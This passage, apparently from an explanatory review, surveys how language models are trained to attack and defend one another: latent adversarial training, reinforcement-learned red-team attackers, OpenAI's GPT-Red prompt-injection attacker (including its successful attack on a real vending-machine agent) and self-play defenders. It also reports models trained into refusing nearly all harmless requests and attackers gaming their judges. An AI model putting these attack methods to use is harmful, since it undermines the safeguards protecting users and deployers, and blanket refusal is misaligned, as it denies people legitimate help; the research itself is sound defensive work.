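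*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of attack for the inner step. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the refusal, which is the training objective with its sign flipped. It can succeed by turning the reply into gibberish, which is not the failure developers worry about. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a particular harmful reply. Compared with training against the targeted attack, training against the untargeted one protected the model about as well from some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and much worse from others.

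They then combined targeted attacks with refusal training and with similar attacks on the model's input layer. On Meta's Llama-3-8B, jailbreaks that supply the start of the model's reply originally succeeded 48.8% of the time. Refusal training alone reduced this to 13.5%, and the full combination reduced it to 6.8%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On the older Llama-2-7B, the combination did at least as well on all but one measure as a method that searches for adversarial text, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

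Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they compared latent adversarial training with their own self-play method. On Llama-3.1-8B, latent adversarial training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 16.3% to 0.0% for plain harmful requests and from 25.9% to 2.3% for disguised ones. But the model also stopped answering almost all the requests in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. It answered 231 of them before the training and one after.

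The objective covers only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything satisfies it perfectly. This is like the small image network that gives every picture the same label. The inner step may worsen the problem because it trains the model to refuse even when its activations resemble those for a request it would normally answer. To prevent blanket refusal, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on ordinary conversations or added a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original answers to harmless requests.

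The collapse is probably not inevitable with this method. On Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest compliance fell less far, from 0.948 to 0.552, and on another set of harmless requests the Llama model's compliance fell only from 0.984 to 0.824. Liu and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to details such as the choice of layers, and they had less reason to tune it than their own method.

### An adversary that learns

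Some adversaries are themselves trained agents. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop or swim while a second policy pushed them off balance. Whenever the robot earned a reward r, the adversary earned −r. Both policies were neural networks of the same size and learned with the same algorithm. Training alternated between periods when the robot learned against a fixed adversary and periods when the adversary learned against a fixed robot.

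This adversary learns by trial which pushes reduce the robot's reward, without using the robot's gradient. It has its own weights, as does each side of a generative adversarial network (an image generator and a network that learns to spot its fakes). It also acquires something like skill. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up even more. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down to steady the pole.

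The robot moves its joints while the adversary applies forces to the robot's feet or body, so the two have different jobs, as a language model's attacker and defender do.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with and without the adversary. On the four harder tasks, the adversarially trained robots scored higher on average even when nothing was pushing them, and they generally coped better with changes in mass and friction. The advantage was smaller among the best policies. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854 with adversarial training and 5,418 without it, but the best hopper and swimmer scored slightly lower with it.

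The adversary's strength needs a limit, because an agent that always fails has nothing to learn from. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this problem in simulated driving. The zero-sum versions performed poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover. The best version gave the adversary an additional, cooperative reward and trained each side against an average of the other's past behaviour. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) also dropped the zero-sum objective, arguing that it can make agents overcautious and training unstable. Their adversary creates difficult but solvable situations, which made training more stable and policies more robust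 in robot control and highway merging.

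## How is a language model trained to attack other models?

Like the adversary that pushed robots off balance, a language-model attacker usually learns by trial and error, without using its target's gradients. Training needs only a score for each of the target's answers, so it works even when the target's weights are secret.

### The training loop

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, divide the process into four steps:

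1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge scores the answer, for example with the probability that it is harmful.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the score to update the attacker, so that prompts with high scores become more likely.

In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the attacker's action, and the target and the judge form its environment. In the basic version, only the attacker learns. Yun and colleagues used an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters against targets with 1.5 to 7 billion. Their judge was Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, and they counted an attack as successful if its estimated probability of harm was above 0.5.

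### Comparison with training an assistant

The attacker's objective is the expected harm minus a KL penalty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write it as

max over π of E[ R(y) − β · KL(π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z)) ]

Here z is the attacker's input, such as an instruction, x is the prompt the attacker writes, and y is the target's answer to x. R is the judge's score for harm. The KL term measures how far the attacker's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that shift is penalized. Without this penalty, the attacker could drift into gibberish that happens to score well.

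Developers commonly train a helpful assistant on an objective of the same form:

max over π of E[ R(y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

| Part of the objective | Assistant | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model in training | A user's request, x | A starting text, z |
| What that model writes | The answer, y | The prompt, x |
| Whose text the judge scores | Its own | The target's |
| What raises R | Helpful, acceptable answers | Harmful answers |
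| KL penalty | Subtracted | Subtracted |

The attacker's objective reverses the judge's reward but keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a developer multiplied the assistant's whole objective by −1, training would also reward the model for moving away from it, which would encourage gibberish.

A larger difference is that the judge scores text written by a model other than the one being trained. Rewarding an assistant for its own harmful answers would produce a harmful assistant, not an attacker. The attacker has to learn what makes another model fail, and its own prompts may look entirely innocent.

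### From human testers to trained attackers

Red teaming was once mostly manual, which made it slow and expensive. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a second language model to generate the attacks. They tried prompting it to write test questions and also training it by reinforcement learning, with a classifier's score as the reward. Prompting tends to produce varied attacks that seldom work, and reinforcement learning makes them more effective but less varied.

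Hong and colleagues tried to get both by adding a reward for novelty. Later in 2024, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI separated the choice of goals from the attacks themselves. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, they first had an ordinary language model list many different goals, each with a criterion that a judge could check in the target's answer. They then trained the attacker to achieve these goals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives the example of illicit advice. One model generates topics, such as how to steal a car, and a separate attacker learns to get ChatGPT to give advice on each.

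The list of goals is easy to produce because the goals themselves don't have to work as attacks. Separate criteria for each goal also made it possible to train attackers for prompt injection, where a single judge can't assess every attack. For example, an answer in French could result from a successful attack, or it could be what the user wanted.

Beutel and colleagues used attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They started from a model without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse to attack. On new prompt-injection goals, the trained attacker succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the same model without attack training.

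### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker gets as much reward for writing one successful prompt a thousand times as for writing a thousand different ones. Training strengthens whatever has worked, so once the attacker has found a few good prompts, it soon writes little else. A defender trained on these prompts will mostly learn to resist a few tricks.

Beutel and colleagues measured this in a second set of tests, where the attackers tried to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe content. Diversity here is the average cosine distance between numerical representations of the prompts, which is 0 if all the prompts are the same.

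| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without attack training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 |
| Full method of Beutel and colleagues | 79% | 0.14 |

The full method has the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewards it for changing its style between them. The method was less successful at keeping the attacker to its assigned goals. Only about 3% of the answers met the criterion specific to the goal, because the attacker could also earn reward from a general moderation score and mostly learned to raise that score. Much of the 79% therefore consists of unsafe answers that had little to do with the goal.

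A stronger KL penalty also makes the prompts more varied, but at a price. Yun and colleagues give the formula for the policy that best satisfies the objective:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(R̄(x)/β)

where R̄(x) is the average harm score of the answers to prompt x. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference model writes only three prompts. It writes an ordinary question 90% of the time, a common attack 9% of the time and a rare attack 1% of the time, and their average harm scores are 0, 0.8 and 0.9. The best policy then depends heavily on β:

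| β | Ordinary question | Common attack | Rare attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 76.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

With a strong penalty, the attacker writes mostly harmless prompts. With a weak one, it drops an attack that works nearly as well as the one it keeps. The middle setting keeps both attacks in this example, but in practice Hong and colleagues found no setting that produced attacks that were both varied and successful. One likely reason is that the attacker learns only from the prompts it is currently writing. If it stops writing the common attack early in training, it gets no further evidence that the attack works.

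### Novelty rewards

Hong and colleagues compare each new prompt with all the prompts the attacker has written so far, and give the attacker a bonus for differences in wording and meaning. The bonus for a trick shrinks as the attacker repeats it. They also reward randomness in the attacker's choice of words.

With this method, an attacker model with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from Meta's LLaMA2-7b-chat. Meta had measured a toxicity rate of 0% for the model on a fixed set of prompts.

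The result is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the judge. In the main text's examples, innocent questions get odd or dismissive answers that are hardly hateful. In one answer, the model tells the user that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the judge gave this an 85% probability of being toxic. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, ran the same method on the same Llama model with Llama Guard as the judge, and the method found no successful prompts. Beutel and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker can earn its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the judge instead of the target.

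### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed what the attacker learns to do with the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the prompts with the highest reward. Their method, based on generative flow networks, trains the attacker to write every prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. It reduces the loss

L(x) = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. R(x) combines the harm score with how natural the prompt is. The loss is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z, so two equally good prompts should appear equally often. If the attacker writes one of them too often, the loss pushes its probability down even though the prompt works. The attacker can also keep learning from prompts it wrote much earlier, which makes it less likely to forget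 them.

This was not enough against models with safety training, because successful prompts were too rare. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, where they trained the original model to imitate all the successful prompts from the first stage, giving each equal weight. Against Google's Gemma-2b-it, the second stage raised the success rate from 11.57% to 85.16%.

On Gemma-2b-it, plain reinforcement learning had a higher success rate than the two-stage method, at 98.45%. But its prompts were almost identical to one another, and they failed completely on nine of ten other models. The two-stage method's prompts succeeded on all ten, at rates between 23% and 77%. The 98.45% therefore overstates how much the plain attacker had learned, since most of it comes from one trick.

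### Changing the target

Yun and colleagues kept the attacker's objective the same and changed the target. At regular intervals, they trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far, reset the attacker to its starting weights, and resumed its training. The old attacks then received little reward, so training pushed the attacker toward new ones. The variety of attacks levelled off after about five rounds.

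To compare this with flow-network training against a fixed target, they tested each method's attacks on a model trained to resist the other's. Attacks found with the changing target succeeded 31.28% of the time, and those found with the fixed target succeeded 0.07%. The additional training added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22 and a half hours, or roughly 6%.

The attacks also helped protect much larger models. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to train Llama-3.3-70B. The larger model then resisted 99.28% of the test attacks, compared with 70.51% when it was trained with prompts from the fixed-target method.

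They also found that standard measures of variety can be misleading, because prompts with very different wording often concerned the same kind of harm, such as invading someone's privacy. When they counted the categories of harm instead, the changing target had a clearer advantage.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, was trained against changing targets with far more computing power. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it alongside varied defenders. The attacker and defenders are separate models, whereas Liu and colleagues used one set of weights for both roles.

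Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender model, such as searching the web or editing code. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert something, such as a search result, and gives the attacker, GPT-Red, a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red can test drafts of its attack on the defender. For each draft, it receives the defender's response and feedback from judges, and it can write code to test many variants. Only the final version counts, and if it breaks the rules of the scenario, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the program inserts it into the task, the defender continues, and both models learn from the result.

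In these tasks, GPT-Red earns its reward by achieving its assigned goal. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. A smaller part of the training covers requests for disallowed content, where a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

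The team's first runs used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that resist different attacks gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's particular weakness. To check whether it did, the researchers trained an early version against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its opponent. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the defender it had trained against.

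In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Defenders trained this way became more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn, even when those attackers could test and refine their attacks.

The full run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, comparable to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Wallace and colleagues describe the run as the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

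### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement.

Part of this gap comes from the chance to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests, so its training also helped. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not.

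A second comparison of GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 used ten new scenarios in which the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data. Each attacker had three independent runs and could use what it learned in one scenario in the next. Both did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. The training seems to have helped most in scenarios where general ability was no longer enough.

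GPT-Red also attacked a working business. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks with customers, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three aims:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest allowed;
- order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50;
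- cancel another customer's order.

It achieved all three against the real agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the result. The result shows that attacks can carry over from practice to a real agent, but not how often they would, because it comes from a single system for which a close simulation was available.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

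After GPT-Red's training ended, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had already done this for several previous models. GPT-5.6 then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or about one in 2,000. In a direct injection, the attack is in the user's own message and tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injections, planted in emails or web pages, were harder to resist:

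| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| Indirect injections chosen for their strength, or from kinds of task left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human-written indirect injections from the competition | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

The test in the third row is deliberately hard. For part of it, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some grading errors also kept any model from reaching a perfect score.

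The 0.05% measures GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. GPT-Red's own training had ended before it was tested against GPT-5.6. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often, and OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers. The results on human-written attacks are better evidence that GPT-5.6 also resists attacks unlike GPT-Red's, although GPT-5.1 had already resisted most human attacks in that competition.

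A model can also become harder to attack by becoming less useful. For example, latent adversarial training made a Llama model refuse nearly all the harmless requests in one test. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for this problem by testing its general ability and how often it refused unnecessarily, and reports that its normal capabilities were unaffected.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders can't use its attacking skills. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks but did not inherit its weights.

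## Can one set of weights learn to attack and to defend?

GPT-Red and the defenders it trained against are separate models. Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses a single language model for both roles. The model attacks or defends depending on its instructions, and training updates the same weights in both roles.

### How Self-RedTeam works

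Each game starts with a request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The model is first instructed to act as the attacker. It rewrites the request without changing its intent, trying to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The same model is then instructed to act as the defender and answers the rewritten request. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged, so that it also practises on plain ones.

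In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes, and its opponent sees only the final text. Training with this private reasoning made the Llama-3.1-8B defender less likely to refuse harmless requests. It answered 85.2% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 52.8% when trained without the reasoning. The difference on Qwen2.5-14B was less than one percentage point.

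A classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. From these labels the defender gets one reward for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
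| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe, helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker therefore does better when it tricks the defender into refusing a harmless request than when the defender answers it. Outside this contest, both roles earn a smaller reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the request's intent.

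The two totals always add up to zero, so a model trained to maximise their sum would learn nothing. Self-RedTeam avoids this by crediting each reward only to the text that the model wrote in that role. Leaving out some technical details, the training step follows

g = E[A_att ∇log π(x | q, attack) + A_def ∇log π(y | x, defend)]

where q is the original request, x is the rewritten one and y is the answer. A_att and A_def are the advantages, which measure how much better each text did than usual. If an attack succeeds, the model becomes more likely to write such prompts when told to attack, and less likely to give such answers when told to defend.

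### Why each role needs its own average

Liu and colleagues calculate the advantages separately for each role, subtracting that role's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. They found this critical for learning from two opposite rewards.

A simplified batch of ten games suggests why. Suppose the winner of each game gets +1 and the loser −1, and the defender wins nine. The table compares the advantages calculated from all 20 rewards together with those calculated for each role:

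| Text | Advantage, roles pooled | Advantage, roles separate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the defender's nine safe answers | +1 | +0.33 |
| The defender's one harmful answer | −1 | −3 |
| Each of the attacker's nine failed prompts | −1 | −0.33 |
| The attacker's one successful prompt | +1 | +3 |

If both roles' rewards are pooled, the opposite rewards average to zero, so training would reinforce nearly everything the defender writes and discourage nearly everything the attacker writes. With a separate average for each role, the one successful attack has nine times the weight of each failed one, so both roles learn most from that unusual game.

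### Results against training one role alone

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One was a Llama model whose tendency to refuse had already been mostly removed. They compared self-play with defender-only training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of prompts. In the main comparison, both methods also included ordinary conversations, because without them the models became much worse at following everyday instructions.

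The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with ready-made jailbreaks. Before this training, the rates ranged from 67.5% to 99.1% on WildJailbreak and from 13.1% to 65.4% on HarmBench.

| Model | WildJailbreak, defender-only | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, defender-only | HarmBench, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
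| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak with every model, but on HarmBench it made little difference for the 7B model and the standard Llama model. The WildJailbreak result may overstate the benefit of self-play because the training requests came from the same collection. Self-play also gave the model 50% more training samples.

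The self-play models were safer but slightly less helpful. On harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, their answer rates were 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower than those of the defender-only models, except for the Llama model without refusals. That model answered 80.6% after self-play and 89.4% after defender-only training, so some of its large safety gain probably comes from refusing more often.

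The researchers also trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn. GPT-4o sorted about 250 of the attacker's prompts into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% used the same one, which embeds the harmful request in a detailed story. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of prompts. This fits Yun and colleagues' earlier finding that a changing target leads to more varied attacks.

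Neither comparison tests the effect of sharing weights, because both change whether the model has an opponent that learns. Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly to save memory and partly to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots, not because two models had performed worse.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues also prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward. In the theorem's simplified game, an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and other safe answers earn between 0 and 1. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward. Let V be the defender's average reward at equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

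1. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching to this policy, so V must be at least 0.
2. Suppose there were a prompt for which the defender's average reward was negative. An attacker that always sent this prompt would reduce the defender's reward to below 0, and therefore below V.
3. The attacker would then gain by switching to that prompt, which is impossible at an equilibrium. So no such prompt exists.

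If the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, a reward of at least 0 means the answer is safe. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and then the proof guarantees only that the average reward is at least 0.

For example, suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which refusal is the best possible answer, so V = 0. If it sent a second prompt instead, the defender would answer safely and very well 60% of the time, earning +1, and unsafely 40% of the time, earning −1. The defender would average 0.2, so the attacker would do worse by switching. The defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would often answer the second prompt unsafely.

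*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, which requires the defender to give the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe answer that earns at least 0, the best answer must also earn at least 0. An optimal defender gives only answers that tie for the highest reward, because it could raise its average by giving any worse answer less often. Every answer it might give therefore earns at least 0 and is safe. In the example, it would have to give the excellent answer every time.

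Both theorems require a refusal, or some other safe answer, to earn at least 0. With the point values in the first table, refusing a harmless request earns exactly 0. If the refusal reward were weighted more heavily than the harm reward, such a refusal would earn less than 0, and the first step of the proof would fail for an attacker that sends harmless requests.

Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be useless. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that if the game rewards only safety, a defender that refuses everything is already optimal. They propose choosing the most helpful defender among those that never fail.

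The theorems also don't show whether one network can play both roles. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays fixed. But when both policies share weights, a training step that improves one may change the other.

### Do the two roles interfere with each other?

The main objection to Self-RedTeam concerns its use of one set of weights to both attack and defend. Wen and colleagues argue that training the same weights toward opposing objectives inevitably produces conflicting gradients. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, add that sharing weights can make attacks less varied and even lead the attacker to refuse its task. Both teams use separate models instead.

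The formula for Self-RedTeam's training step has one term for attacking, g_att, and one for defending, g_def. A small step of size α along the attacker's gradient changes the defender's objective by about

α g_att · g_def

A negative product means learning to attack makes the model worse at defending, and a product of zero means it has no effect on defending.

Opposite rewards do not necessarily produce opposite gradients. They would if the model received them for the same answers to the same requests. In Self-RedTeam, one gradient changes which prompts the model writes when told to attack, and the other changes how it answers when told to defend. The two gradients can still conflict because they change the same weights, and the conflict could be anywhere from negligible to severe.

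In Self-RedTeam, the defenders became more robust while the same weights were learning to attack. This is indirect evidence that the two goals don't conflict severely, but there could be a weaker conflict, since the defenders might have improved more with separate weights. Liu and colleagues did see signs of interference in a Llama model, which sometimes refused to write attacks, and they attribute this partly to the shared weights.

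A second system with shared weights suggests that the conflict is manageable. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so a score of 4 gives them 0.75 and 0.25. On Qwen2.5-7B, six kinds of attack succeeded between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time before training and between 1.3% and 3.0% afterwards. With MART, an earlier method that uses a separate attacker, the rates after training were 6.2% to 26.8%. But these rates don't measure how useful the defender remained. The rewards come only from harmful goals, so a defender that refused everything would get the maximum reward.

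### Attack skill inside the defender

Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model is necessarily unsafe as a defender if it can write harmful attacks when given the right prompt. This concern would remain even if the gradients never conflicted. The finished Self-RedTeam model can still follow the attacker's instruction, and its safety scores come from tests in the defender's role.

A model can know how to disguise a request and still refuse to answer it, so "necessarily unsafe" goes too far. But anyone who obtains the model also obtains a trained attacker. Liu and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend safeguards such as instructing the model to refuse prompts that resemble the attacker's instruction, monitoring it with a safety classifier, and restricting access to its weights. The first two offer little protection once outsiders have the weights, because they can run the model without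 the instruction or the classifier. OpenAI avoids this problem with GPT-Red by keeping its weights separate from those of its public models.

As a compromise, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each role. Both roles can use the original model's knowledge, but learning to attack can't overwrite what the defender has learned. A developer could also release the defender without the attacker's adapter. In tests on three open models, both roles improved, including on attack goals that were not in the training data.

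### What separate models gain

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, uses one model as the attacker and another as the defender. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced HarmBench attack success from 31.6% to 4.7%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it only to 16.8%. But AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways:

- Its judge compares two answers and picks the better one, instead of scoring each answer separately.
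- It generates training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights, instead of the latest weights.
- The attacker's reward is not the exact negative of the defender's.

Paulus and colleagues changed some of these features one at a time. All the versions of AdvGame in this table use separate models:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success |
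|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame, variant closest to Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| AdvGame, answers scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |

With neither the comparing judge nor the averaged weights, AdvGame loses most of its advantage over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench, even though it still uses two separate models. The variant closest to Self-RedTeam scores answers separately, doesn't average the weights, and uses a more similar learning algorithm. It is only 1.9 percentage points better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench, so separate weights can explain little of AdvGame's advantage there. On WildJailbreak it is 18.8 points better, so separate weights may help more, but the attacker's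 different reward could also be responsible.

Averaging seems to help only with AdvGame's comparison-based learning. Adding it to the closest variant raised HarmBench attack success from 14.9% to 33.6%, slightly worse than with no additional training.

The amount of computing also differed. Self-RedTeam trained this model in about three hours on four GPUs, while Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type. A fair test, which Paulus and colleagues did not run, would train AdvGame twice with the same judge, rewards and computing, once with shared weights and once with separate ones.

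AdvGame's full version also did worse than Self-RedTeam on some measures. Its Qwen model answered 94.4% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam. On Llama-3.1-8B, a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam.

The comparison between MAGIC and Self-RedTeam has similar problems. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues first train the attacker to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies, then train the defender and the attacker in turn, keeping the other fixed. On one set of disguised requests, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 2.3% of the time after MAGIC training and 25.5% after Self-RedTeam training. However, the classifier that judged these answers had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, while Self-RedTeam had trained with a different classifier.

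The gap was smaller with GPT-4o as an independent judge. PAIR, an automatic attack that revises its prompt after each failure, succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam. MAGIC probably produces a stronger defender, but the reason could as easily be its special training for the attacker as its separate weights.

### Forgetting old attacks

Separate models can still lose skills during training. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, describe how a defender can become vulnerable to old attacks after the attacker has moved on to new ones. Nothing in the current games rewards the defender for resisting attacks that it no longer meets. They measure forgetting by replaying the attacks that worked at an earlier step t₀ against the defender at a later step t:

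F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

A positive value means that the defender now resists those attacks less well than it did when they first succeeded.

Attackers can get worse too. Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker on four models that it had not trained against. It succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 training steps but only 14.3% after 300, below the 33.5% achieved by a model with no attack training. MAGIC's attacker has its own weights, so sharing weights with a defender can't be the cause. It more likely adapted too closely to its own defender.

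One remedy for forgetting is to keep old attacks and train on them again. Wang and colleagues store the cases where either role did badly, and favour those with the lowest rewards or the fewest replays. They remove a case once the model does well enough on it, but answers are partly random, so a single lucky refusal can remove an attack that would still work on another attempt.

DACE instead estimates how dangerous each stored attack still is. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated success rate is

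(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one recorded success, which gives it an estimated success rate of 2/3. One refusal lowers this to about 1/2, but DACE removes an attack only if the estimate is below 0.45 and rests on more than two recorded attempts. The counts of successes and refusals both shrink by 10% in each round of training, so old results lose influence as the defender changes. DACE favors attacks with high estimates but also retests some whose danger is uncertain. It also gives the attacker a bonus for using less common combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, to keep it from repeating itself.

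With these changes, the attacker kept improving, and its success rate on the four unfamiliar models rose from 63.5% after 150 steps to 67.7% after 300. The defender improved too, with PAIR succeeding against Qwen2.5-7B 17.8% of the time. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, no attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time, so there was little sign that the defenders had forgotten how to resist earlier attacks.

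DACE's defender trained only on single messages and remained vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. X-Teaming, an automatic method that plans such conversations, got harmful answers to 79.1% of requests with up to ten strategies to try for each, down from 94.9% before training.

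## Why is the attacker's reward seldom the exact negative of the defender's?

Using the negative of the defender's reward as the attacker's makes the game zero-sum, which is convenient for proofs. But it also rewards the attacker for every kind of defender failure, including those the red team isn't looking for. Paulus and colleagues decided against negation in AdvGame for this reason.

### Paying for gibberish

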